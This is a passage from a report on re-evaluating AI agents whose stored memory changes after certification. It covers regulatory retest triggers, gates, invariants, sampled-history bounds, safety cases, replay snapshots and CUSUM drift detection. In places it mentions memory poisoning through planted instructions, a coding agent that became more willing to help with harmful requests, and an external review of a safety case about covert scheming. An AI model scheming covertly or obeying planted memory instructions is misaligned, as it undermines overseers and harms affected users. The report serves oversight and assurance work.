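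Few evaluation schedules are designed for agents. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes governance mechanisms for agents as only beginning to emerge, and lists "validated deployment" and "runtime assurance" among ten principles for managing their risks. One private scheme, AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, combines a one-year certificate with technical tests at least every three months. These tests are far more frequent than anything in the EU AI Act. They can show how accumulated memory affects an agent only if the tester uses a copy of the memory from a working installation, because a freshly installed agent has not yet accumulated any.

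Elapsed time is also a crude measure of how much an agent has changed. The recruitment agent wrote 4,000 notes in six months, so a quarterly test would come after about 2,000 notes for this customer. The agent at a small firm that hires twice a year might have written ten by then. It would make more sense to test after a fixed amount of use, such as every 500 notes, or by a set date if the agent hasn't reached that amount. Aircraft operators have long scheduled maintenance this way, by flight hours and landings as well as by months.

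Even testing at sensible intervals can miss a sudden failure, such as the collapse soon after round 50 in the customer-service simulation by Shao and colleagues. Testing every 50 rounds would not have detected it until round 100.

### Gains in capability

Rules for general-purpose AI models mainly address what a model can newly do, such as help someone build a weapon. The earliest triggers used *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 called for evaluations at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed for one at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase or six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities.

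All three have since been replaced, and later versions rely more on judgement. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covers new frontier models, agents that substantially advance the frontier of capability, and unexpectedly large gains from minor updates. It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. DeepMind's later versions provide for regular evaluation of its most powerful models and of any model that might show an exceptional jump in capability. Anthropic's version of February 2026 introduced risk reports every three to six months. An outside certifier would be unlikely to accept a car maker writing its own triggers and rewriting them several times, as these companies have done.

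The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but its signatories use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk and contains all five kinds of trigger. Signatories must write a model report explaining why the risks are acceptable, and update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include further training, access to additional tools, more computing power at the time of use, a material change in how people use the model, serious incidents or near misses, and new findings that cast doubt on the original tests. Signatories must also state in advance which conditions would invalidate their reasoning, and these can include measured thresholds.

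If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment before releasing it. For its most capable models, it must send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed. Between full assessments, it runs lighter evaluations at trigger points it chooses, such as dates, amounts of compute or stages of development.

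This is the broadest set of triggers in any of these rules, and the mention of tools shows that the drafters considered more than the model's weights. A company that gave its chatbot a memory for the first time would have good reason to update its report. After that, the memories stored for each user can grow for years without changing anything the company would describe as the model. The Code binds only companies that make such models, so it does not cover the recruitment provider unless the provider makes one itself.

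California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The law does not define "substantially modified", but large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Outsiders can then check whether a company follows its own definition, though a company that wanted to publish few reports could choose a narrow one.

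Another reason capability triggers fit memory badly is that they can miss the changes it causes. Shao and colleagues' coding agent became more willing to help with harmful requests because of its stored strategies, but a test of its abilities might have shown no difference. Memory can also make a system more capable, as the MERIT benchmark showed, and a capability test with an empty memory would not detect this.

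### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Threshold | Who decides | Would months of memory alone set it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital models (EU) | Listed change or measured effect | Fall in risk-weighted exposures: 1.5% for the group or 15% for the model needs approval; 5% for the model needs notice | The bank classifies; the supervisor can object | Possibly, if it counts as recalibration and lowers capital enough |
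| UN Regulation 156 | Software update | Affects an approved system or function, or old tests no longer cover the vehicle | The manufacturer, then the approval authority | No, unless it arrives as an update |
| US aviation | Change to an approved design | Appreciable effect on airworthiness makes it major | The manufacturer, under the FAA's supervision | Unclear, because the approach suits systems that have stopped learning |
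| Cyber Resilience Act | Change after release | Affects security compliance or intended purpose | The manufacturer | Rarely |
| EU Code of Practice | Change, incident, new evidence or date | Risk justification materially undermined; six months for the most capable models | The model's developer, which reports to the AI Office | Hardly, since it concerns the model |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | New model, agent or conditions of deployment | Substantial gain, or earlier reports no longer apply | OpenAI | Unlikely |
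| Anthropic's policy (October 2024, replaced) | Gain in capability or accumulated improvements | Fourfold effective compute, or six months' worth of improvements | Anthropic | Unlikely |
| SB 53 (California) | New or substantially modified frontier model | The developer defines "substantially modified" | The developer | No |
| AIUC-1 | Date | Tests every three months, new certificate every year | The certifier | Yes, but the test must include the memory |

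The only clear yes in the last column is for a voluntary scheme. Under most of the other rules, nobody checks until someone releases, installs or decides something. The company that makes the product is usually the first to decide whether it has changed enough to need a new evaluation. This is hard to avoid, because only the company knows what it has done.

### Too sensitive or too loose

The bank rules have run for more than ten years and show the problems an oversensitive trigger can cause. According to the EBA, the number of changes that needed approval strained supervisors and delayed improvements, including repairs to known deficiencies. Handling banks' requests also left supervisors less time to investigate problems they had found themselves. A faulty model can therefore stay in use while its replacement awaits approval.

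Looser rules have drawbacks. EBA considered relying on the measured thresholds alone, which would have removed about 70% of the approvals. It judged that reduction unwarranted because a fundamental change to how a model ranks customers may show its effect only at another stage of the business cycle, when more of them default. EBA also considered shortening the list of named changes further and lowering the numerical thresholds to compensate, but this would have flagged mostly changes that needed no follow-up. It settled on a short list of fundamental changes, such as replacing a simple linear model with a neural network, and kept the numerical thresholds for the rest. An agent's notes can also have delayed effects. For example, a bad note about nurses does no harm until the agent's customer advertises for a nurse.

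A small model shows how the costs trade off for scheduled tests. Let a full retest cost c, let harmful changes arise at a rate of r per month, and let each cause harm worth h for every month it goes undetected. With a test every T months, a harmful change goes unnoticed for T/2 months on average, so the total cost per month is

c/T + r·h·T/2.

This is lowest when T = √(2c/(r·h)). In an invented example, a retest costs €20,000 (c), a harmful change arises every 20 months on average (r = 0.05), and each does €40,000 of harm a month (h). The best interval is then √20, or about 4.5 months. Testing and harm together would cost about €8,900 a month at that interval, compared with €21,000 for monthly tests and about €13,700 for yearly tests. The formula assumes that harmful changes are rare and that every test finds them.

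The provider pays for the test, but applicants bear most of the harm. If the provider expects to bear only a tenth of the harm, through lost customers or damages, its best interval is about 14 months, which is √10 times longer than if it bore all the harm. A provider can therefore choose too long an interval without being careless or dishonest, and this is a better argument for outside rules on retesting than suspicion of bad faith.

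Smaller changes can trigger a re-evaluation if the first check takes less work. This is why the bank rules have three tiers and the Code of Practice includes lighter evaluations. For example, a recruitment provider could rerun 100 old applications after every 500 notes, which might take an hour of computing time. It would repeat the full assessment only if the rankings had moved by more than an agreed amount.

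### Splitting and bundling

Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Suppose a bank changes its mortgage model four times, and each change lowers the model's exposures by 4.9%. None of these changes reaches the 5% that requires advance notice, but together they lower the exposures by about 18%, which would have needed approval. The European Commission therefore prohibited banks from splitting one material change into several smaller ones. The EBA's draft adds that modifications of the same nature count as one change. If a bank rolls out a change over more than a year, it may assess the stages separately, but it must notify its supervisor of the plan.

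Memory changes in tiny steps without anyone intending to split up a larger change, so a ban on deliberate splitting would not help. The EBA's wording about modifications of the same nature would fit the 4,000 notes well because they all come from the same mechanism. The provider would therefore assess them together.

Splitting can also happen across products. Under the draft, a change that affects several of a bank's models counts separately for each. Suppose ten models each cover a tenth of a group's exposures, and a change lowers the exposures under every model by 10%. Each model's fall is below the 15% threshold for approval, and it lowers the group's total by only 1%, below the 1.5% threshold. The bank must give notice for every model, but it doesn't need approval, even though the group's exposures fall by 10%. Similarly, if a provider had 500 customers and each customer's memory made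 the agent slightly worse, the combined harm could be large without any single installation reaching the limit.

The opposite trick is to bundle a bad change with a good one. If one modification lowers exposures by 18% and another raises them by 5%, the net fall is about 14% and no longer needs approval on that ground. The draft partly deals with this by requiring banks to break down the combined effect by individual change. Similarly, an AI provider that switched to a more accurate model just as its notes were becoming harmful could report an unchanged error rate. To find the problem, it would have to test the new model with and without the notes.

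A fixed baseline is the best defence against gradual change. The FDA, for example, requires manufacturers to compare each version with the last one cleared. An AI agent's provider can store the original memory and instructions, but if it rents its model, the supplier may have withdrawn the version that the assessors tested. The provider then has only the old outputs to compare with, so it should save many of them, on a varied set of applications, before the first customer starts using the agent.

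## Can one certificate cover a range of states?

Each of these triggers leads to another test. A provider would need fewer tests if its original evidence covered most of the states the agent will reach. In the notation of the first section, the provider has to show that the error stays below ε throughout a large set S, not only in s₀, the state with an empty memory. It can restrict the agent to fewer states or find evidence that covers more of them.

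### Freezing or resetting the state

The simplest option is to keep the agent in the state that the assessors tested. If the recruitment provider switched off note-taking, the original tests would still apply as long as the model, instructions and tools stayed the same. A milder option is to wipe the memory every week. At the example's rate of 4,000 notes in six months, the agent would collect about 150 notes before each reset, and the provider could test it with memories of roughly that size.

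This would remove much of the benefit that the MERIT benchmark measured, and recruiters would have to repeat their corrections every week. The provider could instead collect corrections for three months, test the agent with them, and release them as a read-only memory. But each customer has its own notes, so a provider with 500 customers would have to run 500 tests a quarter.

A reset also affects only what the provider stores. The hiring policy, the suppliers' tools and the mix of applicants can all change while the memory stays empty. The effects of the agent's past actions also remain, which is why Ding and colleagues include external commitments in what an agent must track. An agent that forgets the interviews it arranged last week may offer the same times to someone else.

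### Limiting what the agent can store and connect

The provider could replace free-text notes with a form. If recruiters can set each of five criteria, such as night-shift experience, to low, normal or high, the memory has 3⁵ = 243 possible states, and the provider can test them all before the first sale. This works only for very small memories, because ten criteria give 59,049 states and 20 give about 3.5 billion. Optional tools also multiply the number of states.

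A form leaves out most of what recruiters know, and developers are moving away from forms. *Procedure Inference as Memory* (2026) describes hiring assistants that infer how recruiters make decisions and store the result as procedures in ordinary language. A procedure can record, for example, that a recruiter cares about qualifications only when there are many applicants. But no recruiter has stated the procedure, and it can be wrong. As a middle course, a provider could let the agent store what recruiters said but not what it inferred from their behaviour. The notes would then be easier to check, though the number of possible notes would still be practically unlimited.

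### Enforcing limits outside the model

Ordinary software can enforce some guarantees whatever the memory contains. A *gate* is a program between the model and its tools that checks each action before it takes effect. ContrAgent, the system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), works this way. It blocks a forbidden call by default, but it can also redirect it to a safe alternative or ask a person to decide.

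In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out which rules a gate can guarantee, using the example of an assistant that sends emails and money. A gate can enforce a daily cap on payments to each recipient exactly, because it only has to keep a running total. It can also stop all messages once the user withdraws access. A ban on emailing personal data to strangers is harder to enforce, because it requires a check for whether a text contains personal data, and any such check makes mistakes. A stricter check blocks more legitimate emails. A gate also cannot guarantee that a confirmation eventually follows every payment, because it cannot take back a payment that has already gone out.

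In the recruitment example, a gate could ensure that only recruiters send rejections, that the agent contacts nobody outside the applicant database, and that it books at most 20 interviews a day. These guarantees would hold whether the agent had 4,000 notes or none, provided it could not change the gate's settings.

The provider still has to test the agent with the gate on. Ray shows that tests without a gate do not necessarily predict behaviour with one, because blocking an action changes what the agent does next. For example, an agent that cannot send an email might put the same text in a calendar invitation. A more serious problem for recruitment is that a gate does not prevent a biased ranking, because it allows every step the agent takes to produce one.

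### Certifying the update rule

An assessor could also approve the rule U that changes the state, without examining every state it produces. This requires an *invariant*, a property I that the state always has. The assessor must establish three things:

1. I(s₀) is true, so the agent starts with the property.
2. If I(s) is true, then I(U(s, x, y, e)) is true for every input x, output y and outside event e.
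3. Whenever I(s) is true, the average error is at most ε.

If the first two conditions hold, every later state has the property, however many updates occur. Both are necessary, because an agent that starts with a forbidden tool lacks the property from the beginning, and an agent that starts with the property can lose it in an update. The third condition connects the property to safety, and it usually needs testing as well as proof.

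A provider can check the invariant "no tool outside an approved list" by comparing the initial tools with the list and repeating the comparison before any update adds a tool. A few lines of code can do this, whatever the memory's size. The list must identify exact versions, because a supplier can change what a tool does without changing its name. If the supplier runs the tool on its own servers, the provider may be unable to keep it at the approved version.

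Outside events make even simple invariants harder to preserve. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) discusses an agent with a fixed budget of computing power. The agent's control routine can wait, correct the state or end the contract, and at least one of these must be safe in every permitted state. The proof has to account for computing power used while the routine is working, so the routine must begin shutting the agent down while enough of the budget remains to finish.

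Fair ranking is much harder to preserve. Suppose the invariant is that the share of suitable applicants ranked too low differs by at most three percentage points between older and younger people. A program cannot check this from the notes, because it depends on how the model responds to all of them together, so the provider would have to test the agent after every note. If the agent ranks 7% of suitable applicants too low, a test with 250 suitable applicants in each age group would measure the difference with a standard error of about 2.3 points, which is too large to reliably distinguish a gap of three points from no gap. Even at that size, testing after each of 4,000 notes would require two million rankings.

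*How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) describes a safeguard that needs fewer resources, in which a second AI model checks each retrieved memory for bias and attaches a warning if it finds any. This could catch a note that older people are slow to learn. It would probably miss the notes about "recent experience" discussed earlier, which look harmless individually.

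### The Cognitive Continuity Test

He and Yu (2026), in *The Cognitive Continuity Test*, propose checking each change to an agent's stored state before the change takes effect. A verifier receives the old state, the proposed new state and a signed record of who requested the change, what it alters and what evidence supports it. It replays the change and checks eight kinds of property:

- The new state follows from the right predecessor.
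- Whoever requested the change had the authority to do so.
- The sources exist and match the record.
- Past events remain in the history.
- Nobody has backdated new information.
- Changed beliefs have supporting evidence.
- Changed relationships with users have supporting evidence.
- Protected rules remain in force.

The verdict is "valid", "invalid" or, if required evidence is missing, "indeterminate". He and Yu prove that checking the new state alone is not enough, because an authorised person and an intruder can propose exactly the same state, and only the accompanying record distinguishes the two proposals.

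The verifier gave the correct verdict in all 576 main test cases, which used synthetic records of 24 kinds of change. Ten kinds were legitimate, ten were forbidden and four lacked evidence. A simple check of the similarity between the old and new states admitted 60% of the forbidden changes and rejected 21% of the legitimate ones. Checking only the predecessor and signatures admitted 80% of the forbidden changes. The full check took a median of 6.21 milliseconds for a small change and 421 milliseconds when each main part of the state held 1,024 records. Even at one second per note, checking 4,000 notes would take about 67 minutes.

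The perfect score shows only that the program applies its own rules correctly to artificial records, because the correct answers came from the same rules. He and Yu acknowledge that they tested no real agent and that their comparison methods were deliberately limited. They did not measure how well software can extract such records from ordinary language, or how an agent behaves after it moves to another model. A genuine record can also contain false or harmful information. If an authorised recruiter dislikes career gaps and says so, the resulting note could pass every check.

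He and Yu also prove that if a transitive relation holds between the old and new states at every update, it holds between the first state and the last, so checking each update is enough. "No past event has disappeared" is transitive, but "at most one point less accurate than before" is not, which is why a series of acceptable updates can produce the bio-creep described earlier. Ding and colleagues propose five invariants for persistent agents, all of which an agent that resets after every task satisfies trivially. These also mostly concern records and permissions. One is that deleting an item should also remove whatever the agent derived from it.

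### Testing a sample of histories

To learn how accurate or fair the agent is with a full memory, the provider has to test it with full memories. The provider cannot test every possible one, but it can test a random sample and use the results to calculate the largest share of full memories that could plausibly make the agent inaccurate or unfair.

Call a state bad if the agent's error in it exceeds ε, and let p be the share of bad states in the population from which the provider samples. If it draws n states independently, the probability that none is bad is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

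p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. With no bad states among 300, the provider can be 95% confident that at most 1% are bad. With none among ten, the exact formula gives 26%. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (2026) proves that no method can give a tighter bound from n clean results without assuming more about the distribution. If three of the 300 states turned out to be bad, the bound would rise to about 2.6%.

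The recruitment provider could simulate 300 customers, each with its own recruiters and vacancies, and stop each simulation at a random point between zero and 5,000 notes. This would require about 750,000 simulated corrections. The agent would then rank the same 500 old applications with each of the 300 memories. If every memory passed, the provider could be 95% confident that at most 1% of such memories are bad. Among 500 real customers, about five could still have a bad memory.

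The calculation assumes that the tests recognise every bad state. If they recognise only 80%, the bound becomes 3/(0.8n), or 1.25% for 300 states.

It also assumes that the samples are independent. Testing ten simulated customers at 30 points each may provide as few as ten independent states rather than 300, because one bad early note can affect all 30 tests of that customer. *CORE-RL* (2026), which uses the same kind of bound for control software, resets its simulator before every trial to prevent carry-over. For an agent with memory, the provider has to start each history afresh but let notes accumulate within it, because the test is meant to cover the effects of accumulation.

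### When real histories differ from the sample

Simulated customers will not match real ones exactly. Suppose no state is more than w times as likely in service as in the sample. The share of bad states in service is then at most w times their share in the sampled population, so the bound becomes

3w/n.

If 2% of the simulated customers are hospitals but 40% of the real ones are, hospital memories are 20 times as common in service as in the simulation. With w = 20, a clean sample of 300 guarantees only that at most 20% of memories are bad. The provider would need 6,000 histories to restore the 1% bound. If it knew the real share of hospitals, it could instead draw a new sample in which 40% of the customers are hospitals, which would require far fewer histories.

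The provider can't calculate w from the test results. It has to either assume a value or estimate one from real customers, who may not exist before the first sale. A rare combination, such as a hospital with one recruiter who has very strong opinions, could make w much larger than any comparison of customer types suggests.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) measures how such mismatches affect systems that answer only when they are confident enough. When 30% of requests were outside the system's field, far more than in its calibration data, the share of its answers that were correct fell to 75.3%. Weighting the calibration data to match the requests raised this to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. Weighting could not help when the correct answers to the same requests changed. Similarly, if recruiters start to value a qualification they used to ignore, the provider needs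 new judgements of who is suitable.

For states that the sample could never contain, w is infinite and there is no bound. If no simulated history includes an attacker, even a million clean histories provide no bound for memories with planted instructions. The same is true of a tool released next year.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) shows that very rare states cause nearly as much trouble. Suppose a self-driving car meets snow in one test drive in 2,000, but its owner lives in a snowy region and meets it on every drive. Suppose also that the car is either completely safe or completely unsafe in snow. After 300 random test drives, any estimate of the car's risk will be wrong by at least 21 percentage points on average in the worst case. This figure applies to the least favourable car. Most cars will not behave so differently in snow, but testers cannot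 tell from these drives which kind they have. If they suspect that snow matters, they should deliberately test in it, just as the recruitment provider should test planted notes.

### Getting more from each test

Proof can reduce the number of samples needed. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, use logical analysis to settle the parts of a program that it can handle and sample only the rest. In their illustration, one proof covers 99.43% of the inputs, which makes each sample from the remainder 176 times as informative as a sample from the whole. Suppose 80% of recruitment customers use only the form with 243 states, and the provider has tested every state and found none bad. Sixty clean histories from the customers with free-text notes are then enough to show that at most 5% of those customers' memories are bad, and therefore at most 1% of all memories.

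Their method assumes that the testers know how often each input occurs. Their software handles deterministic programs with whole-number inputs and is far from being able to prove anything about a language model, so in practice the proof has to be about the ordinary software around the model.

A provider may also want to know whether it has seen every important kind of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the next task will produce a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. This is like estimating the chance that the next animal seen in a forest will belong to a species not yet recorded there. The bound remains valid even if testers check it after every task and stop as soon as it is low enough. On records of real coding agents, the method gave tighter bounds than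 a standard alternative.

The bound excludes failures already known to testers, which Li and colleagues assume the developer can fix or plan for. It also requires a fixed distribution of tasks in deployment, although they extend the method to tests drawn from a different distribution. An agent whose memory keeps growing has no fixed distribution of states. The provider could treat each complete history as one sample, but the result would then apply only to histories of the length tested.

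### Behavioural contracts

A *behavioural contract* specifies what an agent must do in a form that software can check. The idea comes from software engineering, where a component must produce a certain result if its user meets certain conditions. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines a contract by its preconditions, its hard and soft rules on behaviour and authority, and its recovery actions. Over a session, the agent must avoid every hard violation with probability at least p. It must also recover from any excessive soft violation within k steps, again with probability at least p.

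For the recruitment agent, contacting an applicant without permission could be a hard violation, while giving a reason unrelated to the job could be a soft violation that the agent must correct within two steps. The hard requirement is difficult to meet in long sessions. An agent that complies at each step with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the other steps, completes 1,000 steps without a violation only 37% of the time.

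*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) adds two features that suit agents. Its contracts accept any outcome from a permitted class, including a justified refusal or a referral to a person, so the agent doesn't have to repeat the same sequence of actions. They can also keep operating limits in a separate document with its own version number. An assessor could then see that a customer had raised the limit on interviews, even if nothing else in the contract had changed.

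Contracts are weakest where harm appears only in the aggregate. The compliance scores that Bhardwaj and colleagues define assess each turn separately from earlier ones. A thousand rankings can show a clear pattern of unfairness even if no single ranking looks unfair. A provider can write a contract about the pattern, but checking it requires the same large tests as the fairness invariant.

Adding a second agent to check the first may help less than it seems. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one failed. If each agent failed on 5% of tasks, both would fail on 0.25% if their failures were independent, but on about 4.7% with this much overlap. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap, but choosing one from a different company did not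 reduce it significantly further.

### Safety cases that change with the system

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can combine contracts, sampled histories and proofs about tools, and it links each claim to the evidence it depends on. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended safety cases for the most capable models and called for research on when and how developers should update them after deployment.

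*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers a template for such updates. The template's main claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe" after a particular update. The developer supports this claim with a record of how it controlled the change, a comparison with the previous version, and safety measurements that stay within limits set in advance. The template requires that there be no statistically significant decline from the previous version or another system. That is a poor standard, because a test with 20 applications will rarely detect even a large decline. A fixed margin, like the one for Fibresolve, forces the developer to run a large enough test. The paper's case study, an AI that helps evaluate bids for government contracts, uses a different template, so it doesn't show how well this one works.

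Developers can save work by tracing which claims a change affects. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes ReASSURE, a method that does this and uses cost estimates to decide which evidence to renew first. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), an update may need only local checks if the component still provides the guarantees that the rest of the system relies on. Replacing one calendar tool with an equivalent one might qualify, but a new method of searching the notes would not, because it changes the model's input and could affect accuracy, fairness and security at once.

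*Reusing Statistical Guarantees Under Change* (2026) stresses that statistical validity belongs to an experiment, not to the number it produced. If the provider changes how the agent writes notes, the provider cannot copy the 1% bound into the new safety case, because the 300 histories were produced under the old note-writing rule.

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how easily such a case can omit state. The company argues in it that the model cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers examined the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They could not tell whether the "AI model" included long-term memory, tools and other software. They also wanted an explanation of how long the case remained valid and what observed behaviour would invalidate it. The company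 had little contact with the reviewers, so it may have answers that it did not publish.

The reviewers also rejected the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The damage required no concealment and came from a change to configuration, a kind of mutable state.

Developers who write their own safety cases have an interest in the conclusion and may overlook evidence against it. Outside review can correct this, but the review discussed here took about four person-months. At that pace, reviewers could never catch up with a case that changes every week. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that traditional cases assume a fairly stable product, fairly stable evidence and changes that people manage, and that agents can undermine all three assumptions.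 Reviewers could keep up more easily if they examined the rules for updating the case and then checked a random selection of updates.

### Leaving room for change

A certificate lasts longer if the system passes by a wide margin. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) applies this to automatic controllers. If tests certify a risk of at most α and the limit is α₀, the certificate stays usable until the risk has risen by more than α₀ − α since certification. The controller checks this before every decision and switches to its most cautious setting if no certificate qualifies.

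The recruitment provider could combine this with the other designs. A gate would control tools and messages, the memory would hold at most 5,000 notes, and the error rate across sampled histories could be at most 7%, although the documentation allows 10%. The error rate could rise by three percentage points before the certificate lapsed, and the agent would then revert to an empty memory. Customers would get a less flexible product, and some good versions would fail the stricter test. The provider would also need a reliable estimate of how far the error rate had risen, which is difficult when nobody knows which rejected applicants were suitable.

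## How can a provider tell that a system has left the assessed range?

A provider can detect some departures from the assessed range without statistics. If the recruitment provider tested its system with memories of up to 5,000 notes, three named tools and office jobs, a short program can check each customer's installation against those limits every night. It would report a memory of more than 5,000 notes, an untested tool such as a calendar, or an advertisement for a non-office job such as nursing.

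A system can also leave the assessed range without breaking any of these limits. The agent may hold 4,000 notes unlike any the provider simulated, or its error rate may rise even though it meets every limit on the list. To detect this, the provider needs records of the agent's past states and a way to decide whether a run of errors is more than chance.

### Snapshots and replay

A *versioned snapshot* is a dated copy of everything that shapes an agent's behaviour at one moment. For the recruitment agent, it would contain the notes, system instructions, permissions, settings, and each tool's description and version. It would also record the exact versions of the model and the software around it. The provider has to save the text of any documents the agent looks up, as well as their file names.

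The provider can save one full copy of the system's state, then log every change with its time and origin. It can use these to rebuild the state at any later moment, without copying everything after each note. It should also save the context behind each ranking, including the notes that the agent retrieved and the replies it got from tools. Current memory systems generally don't record this context.

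Snapshots let the provider replay a past case under an old state and a new one. Suppose the agent ranked an applicant third in March, and a rerun of the same vacancy in September ranks her ninth. Two single results prove very little, so the provider reruns the vacancy 50 times with each month's snapshot. If she reaches the top five in 45 of the March runs and 20 of the September runs, the gap is 50 percentage points with a margin of error of about 16, so the agent has drifted. If she reaches it in about 25 runs under both, the agent never ranked her consistently, and chance could explain the original difference in rank.

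Without the March snapshot, the provider could only run the September agent. It would learn how much the September rankings vary, but not whether they had changed since March. Chance can have a large effect. For example, one memory system got very different scores in three runs of the MERIT benchmark.

El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, treat variability between runs as a finding in its own right, because an agent that fails intermittently may be unacceptable even if its average score is good. They also count the tools and the starting environment as part of what a test measures. A replay should therefore use the saved tool replies. If the calendar has filled up since March, an agent connected to the live calendar will book different interviews even if its own state is the same.

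The provider can also use snapshots to find the cause of a change, by putting one part of the September state at a time into the March agent. It has to use an isolated copy, or the agent might email real applicants or store notes about the test. A replay leaves out people's reactions, so it can show how the March agent would have ranked today's applicants, but not which corrections recruiters would then have made.

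### Storage, privacy and deletion

Storing the notes costs little. A 50-word note takes up about 300 bytes, so 4,000 notes fill about 1.2 megabytes. Full weekly copies for 500 customers would total about 31 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Saved contexts take more space because they contain whole applications, but they are still mostly text.

Privacy is a much harder problem, because the snapshots contain CVs and recruiters' remarks about named people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. It also gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions, such as when another law requires the company to keep it. But the AI Act requires companies to keep logs. Nannini and colleagues list two draft standards that deal with logs, prEN 18229-1 and prEN ISO/IEC 24970, but neither had become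 a harmonised standard by October 2026. For now, providers must decide for themselves how much detail to record.

If an applicant has a valid claim to erasure, the provider has to remove her data from old snapshots as well as from the live system. A common technique is to encrypt each person's data with a separate key, so that destroying the key makes every copy unreadable. This doesn't work for a note the agent wrote about her in its own words, unless the provider has recorded which application the note came from.

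Every deletion also makes replay less exact, because the rebuilt March state lacks something the March agent had. The provider should log the gap and rerun some test cases to see whether it matters. For cases it wants to keep for years, it could use invented applications or ask applicants for permission. If the provider deletes all snapshots after six months, it also can't trace a drift that took a year.

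### The cumulative-sum test

Replay compares dates that somebody has picked. To notice a rise in errors as it happens, the provider has to check results continuously, and simple counting works badly for this. Suppose the normal error rate is 2% and the provider counts errors in batches of 100 cases. An alarm set at four errors would go off falsely in about one batch in seven. An alarm set at seven would rarely be false, but if the error rate doubled to 4%, it would go off in only about one batch in nine.

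The *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, carries evidence over from one case to the next. The provider chooses a normal error rate q₀ and a higher rate q₁ that it wants to detect. After each case, it adds a score z to a running total C, which can't fall below zero:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ).

It raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold b. For yes-or-no outcomes, Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, give the scores as

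- z = ln(q₁/q₀) after an error, and
- z = ln((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)) after a correct result.

Without the floor at zero, a long good period would push the total below zero, and a later series of errors would have to bring it back up before anyone noticed them.

For a rise from 2% to 4%, an error adds ln 2 ≈ 0.693 and a correct result subtracts about 0.0206, so about 34 correct results cancel one error. At the normal rate, an error occurs only once in 50 cases, and the total keeps falling back to zero. At 4%, one occurs every 25 cases and the total climbs by an average of

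D = 0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206 ≈ 0.0079

per case. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how easily data can distinguish the new error rate from the old.

*Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) shows that a threshold of b gives more than eᵇ cases between false alarms on average, and that detection takes about b/D cases. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains this formula intuitively as the evidence the test must collect, which depends on the limit on false alarms, divided by D, the average evidence from each case after the change. To limit false alarms to at most about one per 10,000 cases, the provider can set b = ln 10,000 ≈ 9.21. Detection then takes about 9.21/0.0079, or roughly 1,160 labelled cases, meaning cases for which somebody has established the right answer. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of Gary Lorden's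 work in statistics, Lorden proved in 1971 that no method has a shorter worst-case delay in the limit of ever rarer false alarms.

For rare errors, 1,160 is a cautious estimate. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, simulated a test for a rise from 0.6% to 0.9% in the share of newborns with poor scores on a quick health check. With a threshold of 1, false alarms came every 1,730 births on average, and detection took 710. For the same rate of false alarms, the simple formula, which is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare, would predict a delay of about 11,400 births. When each case provides so little evidence, the total seldom climbs far by chance, so a much lower threshold is enough.

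A finer approximation, which comes within 3% of these simulated figures, gives

- (eᵃ − a − 1)/0.0063 cases between false alarms, and
- (e⁻ᵃ + a − 1)/0.0079 cases until detection,

where a is the threshold plus a third of the score for an error, and 0.0063 is the average fall per case at the normal rate. With a threshold of 4, a is 4.23. False alarms then come about every 10,000 cases, and detection takes about 410. A provider that used the threshold of 9.21 would wait more than twice as long, in return for a false alarm only about every two million cases.

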